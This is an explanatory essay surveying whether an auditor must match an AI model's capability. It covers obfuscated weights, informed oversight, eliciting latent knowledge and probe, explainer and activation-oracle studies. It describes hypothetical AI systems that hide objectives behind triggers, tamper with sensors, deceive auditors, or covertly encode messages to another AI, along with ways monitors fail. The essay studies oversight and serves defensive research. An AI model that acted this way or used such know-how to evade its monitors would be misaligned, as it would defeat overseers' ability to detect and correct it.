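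According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated to hide how it works, which would include a neural network. If a developer could do this to a model's weights, ARC says, ordinary analysis of the finished model would be "hopeless in the worst case". An auditor could read every weight and activation but would learn nothing useful beyond what they could learn from the outputs.

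The strict guarantee applies only to programs that give the same output on every input. A trigger changes some outputs, so the guarantee alone does not show that an auditor would miss one. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect in certain kinds of network. It is much less clear that anyone could do this to a frontier model, because general-purpose obfuscation makes programs enormously slower and ordinary training is not designed to hide anything.

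A more capable auditor could not get past such a barrier unless it could break the cryptography. An auditor as capable as the target, or even an exact copy of it, would be no better able to read the weights, because running a network doesn't require knowing how its weights work. The hardness results also limit how much greater capability helps. If checking an explanation means trying every setting of the free inputs, an auditor with a thousand times more computing power can handle only about ten more free input bits.

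This is a problem for the understanding argument, which says that because networks are hard to read, the auditor should be as capable as the target. Such an auditor would do better than a weaker one if the difficulty came from unfamiliar concepts. But if the weights were obfuscated, both would need other information, such as how the developer produced them.

### Watching the network form

ARC's response is to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights, before anyone can disguise it. ARC believes this is necessary to build probes that still work when someone is trying to defeat them.

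ARC uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data, as an example of what an observer could know. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed together determine all its weights. Someone who had only the weights would struggle to recover this short description, but the developer had it from the beginning. The description is slow to use because using it means repeating the training. ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that reproduce the network faster, and giving the whole series to its estimators as advice. It suspects a close connection between watching a network form and having a short description of the process that produced it, but says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

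Matolcsi (2025), who used to work at ARC, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an algorithm could build the right explanation even with full access to the training. Matolcsi points out that training has a simple rule, which is that a network should store whatever improves its performance. An explanation has to account for any scheming, where the model only pretends to share its developers' aims, even if the scheming doesn't affect performance. It also has to leave out countless other details that don't affect performance. Matolcsi sees no rule that would do both.

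In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the plan no longer needs such a rule. The explanation would cover all the structure the network had learned, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by running longer on each question. The researcher conceded that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may require another n bits of advice. In an audit, a question about one particular 1,000-bit prompt might need 1,000 bits of advice about that prompt, and it isn't obvious who would supply them to an auditor that doesn't trust the developer.

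Watching training also requires much more access than inspecting the finished weights. The auditor has to start with the first random weights, because any structure already present when observation begins is as hard to read as it would be in a finished network. The developer could save the weights after every update for an auditor to study later. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, and 500,000 copies would take up an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Handing over the seed, the code and the training data in their exact order would take far less storage, but the auditor would have to repeat the entire training run.

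For the two rivals, this means agreeing on an audit before training starts. They would need a sealed system that can observe or repeat the training, not just run the finished model, and the developer would have to give that system its data and methods as well as its weights. If the frontier model has already finished training and nobody kept the records, the other side can't check how it was trained.

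## Must an auditor know everything the audited model knows?

Even an auditor that can watch a model's whole training may not recognise what it sees. In 2016 Christiano described a problem called informed oversight, in which an overseer trains a less intelligent agent by scoring its work. Suppose the agent has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better writer and critic, but it would have to search every published book to find the source, while the agent only had to read that one. If the story is good, the overseer gives it a high score and so rewards plagiarism.

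*Informed oversight*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives further examples. An agent fills in part of a sudoku that has many solutions, and its entries count as correct if they fit at least one of them. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the agent's entries. The agent can prove its entries correct by showing its full solution. It can't do that if its task is to produce a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in the pixels. A commenter on the entry points out that a short proof can show that such a picture is bad, but no short proof can show that it is good, and the same asymmetry applies to hidden triggers.

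One remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's activations, which may contain a pattern that reflects the match between the story and the book. But to identify that pattern, the overseer has to understand how the agent encodes information. Christiano compares this to computer security, where someone can watch every bit that crosses a network connection and still not recognise an attack.

A reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent trained this way would fall behind its competitors. Actions also can't be cleanly divided by whether the overseer understands them, because every action has some consequences it understands and some it doesn't.

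The informed oversight problem supports the sceptics better than a general appeal to capability does. Training keeps whatever improves the score, so a network can learn facts that nobody set out to teach it. Any fact the auditor doesn't know could be the one that matters, and an auditor with more intelligence or computing power than the network could still lack it. But the plagiarism example also suggests that matching the network's capability isn't enough, since the overseer in that example was already more capable than the agent.

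### Being at least as well informed

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what the overseer would need. Let C be any computation, such as a neural network, and A[C] be a question-answering system set up to oversee it. The family of systems A is "ascription universal" if, for every C, A[C] is at least as well informed as any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to C.

A[C]'s beliefs are its answers to questions. C may not answer questions, so an observer has to infer its beliefs another way. An observer might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a certain line of play wins for black. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, the observer might conclude that it knows the number is prime. Ascribing a belief to C is reasonable if the ascription doesn't itself supply the hard computation needed to reach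 that belief. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because "yes" is the right answer.

Christiano defines "at least as well informed" by what an observer would trust. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of A[C] and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

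𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose A[C] puts the chance that a plan would damage a power station at 5 per cent, and an engineer finds that C's activations imply 60 per cent. If A[C] dominates C, an observer who learns both figures will still put the chance at 5 per cent, because they believe A[C] has already accounted for whatever led C to 60. If the engineer's finding would change the observer's estimate, A[C] does not dominate C.

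An auditor that met this standard would be hard to trick. If the target proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, the auditor would know about the backdoor, because the target does. But the guarantee holds only from a particular observer's point of view. Christiano notes that a debate judged by someone called Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. The two rivals start with different knowledge, so they could disagree about whether the same auditor meets the standard without either being mistaken.

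The standard also calls for an auditor more powerful than the target, C. Christiano wants the auditor, A[C], to be "only slightly more powerful than C itself". In the practical version, A[C] may also use C as a hint, for instance by sharing the network's weights and activations throughout training.

Even this might not be enough to certify a model. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. During the audit the model has no belief that it will turn on its users, so an auditor that knows everything the model knows could miss the danger. Christiano suggests searching over descriptions of situations, such as "someone has published the factors", so that the auditor doesn't have to find the factors itself. The auditor would then need to work out how the model would respond to a situation without being able to produce it.

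Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raises a related difficulty in *nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose a system searches for ways to betray its overseers, and training then condenses the results into a table of responses. Ascribing beliefs to the table would be odd. Hubinger therefore wants the definition to include the beliefs of whatever helped create a system, which would require the auditor to be well informed about the training as well as the finished network.

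### Reasoning that just works

Christiano tested the idea on computations that search for a program f that predicts past data well, then apply f to new questions. His proposed overseer was HCH, an idealised organisation in which a person can pass questions to others, who can do the same. How hard f is to oversee depends on how f reasons.

If the audited model makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the auditor can check whether those rules explain the past data. If they do, the auditor can conclude that the rules are probably true and make the same deductions itself.

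A detailed physical model is harder to oversee. Suppose f simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. The positions of the atoms may determine whether Alice is angry, but no variable in the simulation stands for anger, so the overseer has to find a rule that connects atoms to moods. Christiano hopes that finding this rule isn't much harder than finding the physics.

His example of "alien reasoning" is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a square table whose rows and columns stand for unlabelled properties of the world. The number in row i and column j is treated as the probability that properties i and j both hold, so the numbers have to obey constraints. For instance, if properties i and j together imply property k, the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. The program picks the table with the largest determinant among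 those that meet the constraints, then reads its forecast from the top left entry.

A good record of forecasts is a reason to trust the corner entry, but it is much weaker evidence about the other entries, which could include the chance that somebody is about to sabotage the exchange. There is a mathematical argument that such a table should tend to contain accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't think an overseer could rely on finding it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a comprehensible version might be far longer than the program. Other methods that work well may have no such argument. He hopes an overseer could instead guess what the rows stand for and accept the guess if it explained both the constraints and the successful forecasts, but he calls this discussion speculative.

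Christiano is "much more worried" about opaque computations that just work than about programs that design other programs. If a program f has good reasons to trust the program it designs, an overseer that knows what f knows has the same reasons.

The understanding argument is strongest when the target's reasoning is alien, because the auditor then has to learn the target's concepts or find a way to translate them. How much of a frontier model's reasoning is alien in this sense is an empirical question that we can't answer from the example.

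### What the camera doesn't show

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the translation problem into a concrete puzzle. An AI system operates the equipment in a vault to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People look at the predicted footage and approve the sequences that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a robber take the diamond and leave a convincing fake.

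If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage because it has inferred that the robber will leave a fake, then information about the theft exists somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a network "knows", but they look, roughly, for a feature of the computation that reliably tracks a fact and improves the predictions because it tracks that fact. They aim to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

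Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
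| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

Christiano and colleagues would train the reporter only on cases that people can judge with confidence, like those in the first two rows. The translator and the simulator both answer these perfectly, so training doesn't favour the translator. If a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

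If an auditor trains a reader of activations on questions with known answers, the reader might learn to predict what the auditor would have believed without it. It would then be least useful against a target that is good at deceiving the auditor.

### Fixes that failed on paper

Christiano and colleagues tested a training method by trying to describe a conceivable network for which the method would produce the human simulator or another dishonest reporter. They began with better training data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. An ordinary human simulator would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that considered every trick a human could think of would get them right and still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

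AI assistants might teach people the physics they lack. However, a network may learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than it would take to explain why they fold that way, so it might never be practical for human understanding to catch up. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

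They also considered ways to penalise the simulator for how it works. The last row of the table shows one proposal from a prize contest that ARC ran soon afterwards.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Why this should count against the simulator | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| is complicated | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a huge predictor may be more complicated still |
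| takes a long time to compute | It reasons through the footage for every question | Human reasoning may be quick compared with searching a huge predictor |
| uses late stages of the predictor's computation | It needs the finished footage | What people will believe may be settled before the truth is |
| works with many different predictors | It needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | It can memorise one predictor and answer nonsense for the rest |
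| is inconsistent across different cases | It judges each case separately | It can learn to tell consistent stories |
| changes its answer abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly | Its answer flips when tampering becomes too fast to see | The predictor's state may itself be abrupt, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence |

The third row is less obvious than the others. A robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains undecided. A reporter rewarded for using only early stages of the computation can answer "safe" at that point.

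Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals from the contest, which paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. A popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI in code. For example, it could make up details about the dark side of the moon, which no camera in the vault could contradict, and choose them according to a pattern the second AI had learned.

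These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Several require an enormous predictor, and the one against penalising computation time also requires that human reasoning take fairly little computation to imitate. Christiano and colleagues thought that penalty was more promising than their earlier ideas, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50 per cent. But they were looking for a solution that would need only slightly more resources than training the predictor, and a weak auditor brought in after training would have far fewer.

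### Does the auditor need all of it?

Wei Dai asked Christiano, in a discussion of informed oversight, whether an overseer has to reverse engineer a model completely or only understand it well enough to make sure it isn't doing anything malign, which might be much easier. Christiano answered that the overseer must understand what facts the model "knows". This requires less than understanding everything the model does, and it doesn't depend on what counts as malign. His example was linear regression, which fits a line or a similar simple formula to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the same formula by hand, but Christiano thinks the regression probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't.

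This is a concession to the optimists. In the vault example, an auditor who learns that the diamond is gone doesn't need to know how the robber beat the camera. Like the lie-detection probes, this example suggests that the understanding argument's first premise is too strong. But Christiano doesn't grant Dai's suggestion that the auditor could confine itself to harmful reasoning. Whether a fact is harmful can depend on how the agent uses it. Knowing the text of an obscure book is harmless until the agent passes it off as its own work. An auditor can skip the harmless facts only if it can recognise them without first learning them all.

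The Alignment Research Center's work on explanations suggests how an auditor could reject a plan without knowing everything the model knows. Suppose a model predicts that a plan will lead to a smiling face appearing on camera. The Center wants an explanation specific enough to distinguish whether the model predicts the face because a person will be there or because somebody will tamper with the camera. As a caricature, imagine that one neuron is active whenever the model expects a person to be there. If the model predicts a face while that neuron is inactive, something unusual is producing the face, and the auditor can reject the plan without finding out what it is. Christiano doesn't expect real networks to have such a neuron, but he argues that finding any explanation is much easier than finding one that people can understand.

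This seems the most promising way for partial understanding to be enough. It depends on a set of normal cases in which good results have good causes. That assumption is reasonable for a camera that nobody has yet had the means to fool. It is harder for the rivals to make, because a model that acquired a hidden objective early in training may have behaved well ever since in order to be deployed. Its good behaviour would then have the same bad cause in every case, so no case would look unusual.

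### An auditor made of many weak steps

Many weak steps might add up to a strong auditor, even though sceptics say that a weaker auditor can't judge the target. HCH and debate both rely on combining weak steps in this way. Christiano hopes to show that, for some fixed k, HCH with k times the budget would know everything that HCH with the original budget knows. The rivals could try something similar by running thousands of copies of an old model that both sides trust, giving each a small part of the audit.

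Each part of such an auditor would be weak, but the whole would use more computing power than the target, so anyone who gives this reply accepts much of the sceptics' claim about computing power. The auditor also needs a source of knowledge. If no copy of the old model has read the obscure book, a thousand copies won't recognise the stolen story. Christiano's practical designs deal with this by letting the overseer look up individual examples in the target's training data, which the developer would have to hand over. An auditor that works in small steps also has trouble with alien reasoning, which may not divide into pieces that a weak model can judge.

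Copies also tend to fail together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents used for safety research may produce more correlated outputs than human researchers do, because the agents share weights, data and training. Suppose each of five checkers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. All five will miss it in about one audit in 3,000 if their errors are independent, but in one audit in five if they are copies that always make the same errors. The rivals could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, provided both sides trusted every one of them.

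### Borrowing the target's work

An auditor might also save effort by using what the target has already computed. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules without the code. If people could read the code and watch it run, they might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to everyday objects. Once somebody found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right.

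If networks are like this, an auditor could know far less than the target and still learn what it needs. The second premise of the understanding argument would then be wrong, because translating a concept would be much easier than discovering it. But a large network could need a large dictionary. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables, where answering almost any question might require consulting a great many of them. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano judged that none of his designs for sharing a network's weights or training data with its overseer would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism. Researchers have since begun to measure how much a smaller model can learn from a larger one's activations.

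Reading the target's activations doesn't require trusting the target, but an auditor built from the target's own weights might share its hidden objective.

### What if the target doesn't know either?

All these plans assume that the target contains the information the auditor wants. Christiano calls one version of this assumption "tractability of discrimination". It is the conjecture that one can efficiently find a procedure to distinguish actions that lead to good camera footage because people are safe from actions that do so because someone has tampered with the camera. If the conjecture is false, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations wouldn't be enough to train an honest reporter, because training couldn't find a procedure that gives the right answers. In a sense, the model itself wouldn't contain the information that it was tampering with the camera.

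Christiano's best illustration comes from prime numbers. If n is prime and a is any smaller positive whole number, dividing a^n by n leaves a remainder of a. The Fermat test uses this fact to check quickly whether a number might be prime. For example, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime. But some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every a. One is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

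Suppose a network had learned no better primality test than Fermat's, and someone used it to search for a prime with some rare extra property. If many more Carmichael numbers than primes had that property, the search would probably return a Carmichael number. The network would contain no hidden knowledge of the error, since nothing in its computation distinguishes a Carmichael number such as 561 from a prime. Similarly, a predictor might forecast smiling faces accurately without internally distinguishing real people from a faked image.

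Better tests for primes exist. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. For a prime n, among the numbers below n, only 1 and n − 1 can leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by n, so 561 can't be prime. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found tests like this one in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive the better test from Fermat's automatically.

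He knows of no function that produces the same output in two clearly distinct ways that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. He doesn't count obfuscated programs as counterexamples, because whoever produced the program could at the same time have produced a procedure for telling the cases apart. That doesn't help the rivals much, since the developer might have such a procedure while they have no feasible way to find it.

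If the conjecture fails, an exact copy of the target would do no better than a weaker auditor, and a more capable auditor would help only if it could find a test that the target lacks. One commenter objected that a model that can't tell tampering from success isn't capable enough, and that more training would fix this. Christiano replied that a system can be dangerous without making the distinction, because it can generate many possible actions, predict how each will look and carry out the one that looks best, which may well be tampering.

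Such a model might have no hidden objective for the rivals' auditor to find, so it could pass an honest and thorough audit. The protection would then have to come from outside the model. Christiano considers making cameras and other sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier than fooling them. He finds this option frightening because only the strength of the defences would stop the most capable systems from tampering with the sensors.

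## Does a reader of activations have to be as capable as the model it reads?

Even when a target contains the information an auditor wants, the auditor needs a reader, meaning a probe or model that reports what the activations contain. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff.

One way to choose the weights is to average the activations for each of two kinds of labelled example, then subtract one average from the other. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (1, 4) when the model processes a safety test and (3, 1) when it processes an ordinary request. The difference, (−2, 3), gives the weights. An activation of (1, 3) then scores −2 + 9 = 7, and one of (3, 2) scores −6 + 6 = 0. The point halfway between the two averages scores 3.5. With that score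 as the threshold, the probe classifies the first activation as a test and the second as an ordinary request.

A linear probe on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 8,192 weights, one for each number in the activation at a given layer. The probe does 8,192 multiplications to read one activation. The model does about 70 billion for each word it processes, over eight million times as many. Like the lie-detection probes described earlier, this probe relies on work the model has already done. For example, no fixed weighted sum of a number's digits gives its smallest prime factor. But if a model had computed that the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 89 and stored the 89 in its activations, a weighted sum of those activations might recover it.

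### Probes on larger and larger models

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes detected deception more accurately in larger models. If a reader had to be about as capable as its target, the same kind of probe should have done worse on them. The researchers trained the probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models above seven billion parameters and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason. Small models may not represent deception clearly enough for a probe to find it, in which case a more capable target is easier to read.

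The evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that probes picked up a stronger signal from larger models in all four families it tested. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such trend. In the scores below, as in those for the lie-detection probes, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

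| Family | Best probe score, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) | 0.87, 0.69 |

Some of these probes may have detected only which words the prompts contained, rather than a judgement by the model. The probe on the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters must have done so, because it worked best on the input to the first of 48 layers, where the model has only looked up a list of numbers for each word. In other models, the probe did seem to find something the model didn't express. It scored 0.79 on the Qwen model with three billion parameters, which was right only 47.5 per cent of the time when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt was a test.

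Neither pattern supports the idea that large models are harder to read because they are more capable. But the researchers used both kinds of probe to look for a property they could already label.

### Who supplies the labels?

Training a probe takes little computing power, but someone has to know the right answers for the training examples. For lie detection, researchers usually have a model produce the same statement twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several false cues that researchers have found such probes relying on, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was. If a cue accompanied lies in training but later appears in honest replies and not in lies, the probe can mislabel both.

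In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when an added instruction had told the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without one. The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction more than the deception. Greater model size was no obstacle, since the best score on unprompted deception came from the 70-billion-parameter model.

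Better training labels improve probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement also worked on the other four. They did poorly when a model lied to please its user, and on a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. A probe trained on all these kinds together did well on all of them. The information was therefore present in the activations, and the narrower probes failed because their training data lacked the right examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes, all of them linear, and found that they differed most in their training data.

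*Did you lie?* (2026) tries to get more reliable labels from the target model. After each reply, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and train a probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They throw out examples in which an honest model says it lied. They train a new probe for every target, including every fine-tuned version of the same model.

The two rivals could do this for lies about geography or arithmetic, where they know the truth. For hidden objectives, they would have to rely on planted examples. These may not resemble real hidden objectives, and a more capable probe would not remove that risk.

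### Explaining oneself and explaining others

A language model can also be the reader, answering in words instead of giving a score. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can, an advantage they call privileged access. They trained "explainer" models on three tasks whose correct answers come from experiments on the model being explained.

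1. Describe a feature, which is a particular direction in the target's activations. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
2. Predict what happens when someone swaps activations. The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
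3. Predict what happens when someone removes part of the prompt. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts its answer without the hint.

The most detailed comparison uses the first task, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The explainers trained only on features. For features, the score is another model's grade of how closely the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 new features matched reference descriptions. For full activations, which contain many features at once, the score measures how well a description of an activation predicts where in a text the target's activations will point in the same direction. Both scores are out of 100. The last column gives one measure of how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's on the same text.

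| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | identical |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, unaligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21% |
| No explainer: copy the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | – |

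Capability didn't decide which model explained the target best. On full activations, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than looking up the most similar training feature, even after alignment. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with the same architecture as the target and very similar training, explained the target about as well as the target explained itself. So an explainer doesn't need exactly the same weights as the target to do this well, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model is a good explainer when its activations are similar to the target's.

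The comparison was somewhat unfair to the large model. Its activations contain 8,192 numbers and the target's contain 4,096, so it needed a projection, a table of weights that converts one format to the other. In the unaligned version, this table started random. The researchers also trained the large model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The same restriction applied to the projection, so training could make only limited corrections to the random table. LoRA doesn't seem to be a handicap in itself, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.0 and 50.6 with it.

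For the aligned version, the researchers first adjusted the projection so that the target's converted activations resembled the large model's activations on the same text. This raised the score on new features by ten points and nearly tripled the score on full activations. On a second measure for new features, which tests how well a description predicts when the feature is active, the aligned model scored 45.2 and the target 45.1. Much of the target's advantage on this task therefore came from not needing a translation, and a better translation might reduce it further.

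The grading also adds noise. The researchers reviewed 100 descriptions that had received the lowest grade and attributed more than 40 of the failures to poor reference descriptions and only about 27 to unexplained mistakes by the explainer.

A reader that is more similar to the target also needs fewer labelled examples. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8 per cent of the total), the target reached 71 per cent of its final score on new features. Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than the target's. An outside auditor might therefore need many more labelled examples than the developer to build an equally good reader.

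### What privileged access consists of

The other two tasks give the same ranking. The table shows how often each explainer predicted the result exactly.

| Target | Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

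Li and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as the weaker explainer overall, yet it predicted its own behaviour better than Qwen3-8B did. But these results are limited evidence about reading activations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself without showing it the swapped activation, it still got 59.9 per cent exactly right, compared with 64.0 per cent with the activation. The removed-hint task involves no activations. A model can do well on both tasks largely from information about how it tends to answer, which an outsider could get by running the target many times.

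No explainer in these experiments was clearly weaker than its target. The closest case was Llama-3.1-8B explaining Gemma-2-9B, which is slightly larger and from another family. Llama scored 34 on new features, barely above the 33 from looking up the most similar training feature. Gemma-2-9B scored 43 when explaining itself, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57. Li and colleagues think the instruction-tuned version did better because its extra abilities outweighed the slight difference in its activations.

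### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by giving a language model a prompt such as "Is this sentiment positive?" with placeholders in front of it. Partway through the oracle's own computation, they add one of the target's activations at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's activation at that position and v is the target's, the new activation is

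h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This keeps the direction of the target's activation and rescales it to the size the oracle is used to.

The oracle then trains on about a million examples of three types. In one, it answers questions about instructions the target had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text the target had read. In the third, it predicts up to 20 words or word fragments that came before or after the activations. Examples of the third type need no labeling, so researchers can make as many as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) for an oracle with eight billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

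The hardest tests used models trained to conceal information. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. Black-box prompting did better still, according to Anthropic, which took part in the research.

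In a third test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then prompted them with only a person's name. The oracles tried to recover facts the models had learned, such as the person's favourite food, from the activations. The oracles for three open models succeeded about 14 per cent of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 35 per cent of the time. Training the oracles on more varied data improved nearly all the results, which suggests that larger training sets could produce better oracles.

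However, these results don't show that a weak reader can read a strong model. Each oracle began as a copy of the model it would read, or of that model before the researchers made it keep secrets. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same setup, in which the oracle and target share all their weights except for two small sets of LoRA corrections. The oracle also does more computation than the target did to produce the activation, because it has to generate an answer several words long.

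### Small readers and large targets

Two projects have tested smaller readers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a trained network, called an adapter, to convert the target model's activations into a form the reader can process as if it were words. The reader answers questions about a text that only the target has seen. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen reader with four billion parameters scored 0.369 on a measure of similarity to the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Llama scored 0.379 when reading its own activations. The gap was wider on questions about specific facts, where Qwen scored 0.402 and Llama scored 0.421.

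The same small reader got its highest score, 0.377, on a Yi model with 34 billion parameters, so that model's greater size didn't make it harder to read. Larger readers did better on the Llama target, with scores rising from 0.323 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.388 at 14 billion. The largest reader did slightly better than the target itself, despite coming from a different model family. A reader's capability seems to help once a good adapter has accounted for the difference in representations.

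Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar adapter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, but had the reader reconstruct the text instead of answering questions. A separate model then tried to answer questions from the reconstruction. After basic training, they repeatedly had the reader produce several reconstructions and trained it to prefer the better ones. The target model was Mistral-Small-24B, and the maximum score is again 1.

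| Reader | Basic training | One round of preference training | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (24 billion parameters) | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 |

A reader with a sixth of the target's parameters ended up scoring higher than the target. The smallest reader, with a fortieth of the target's parameters, did slightly better on the same test than an activation oracle built from the target, which scored 0.496.

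The final ranking is only tentative evidence, partly because a Qwen model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The readers may have learned to produce what that grader scores highly, and the smaller readers are also Qwen models. More than half of the target's final reconstructions were mostly repeated phrases, compared with 30 per cent of Qwen3-4B's, so preference training may have damaged the target's reading more than Qwen3-4B's. On a different target, Zhao and colleagues found that after one round, larger readers did better at every size they tried. The safer conclusion is that a reader's training can matter as much as its size.

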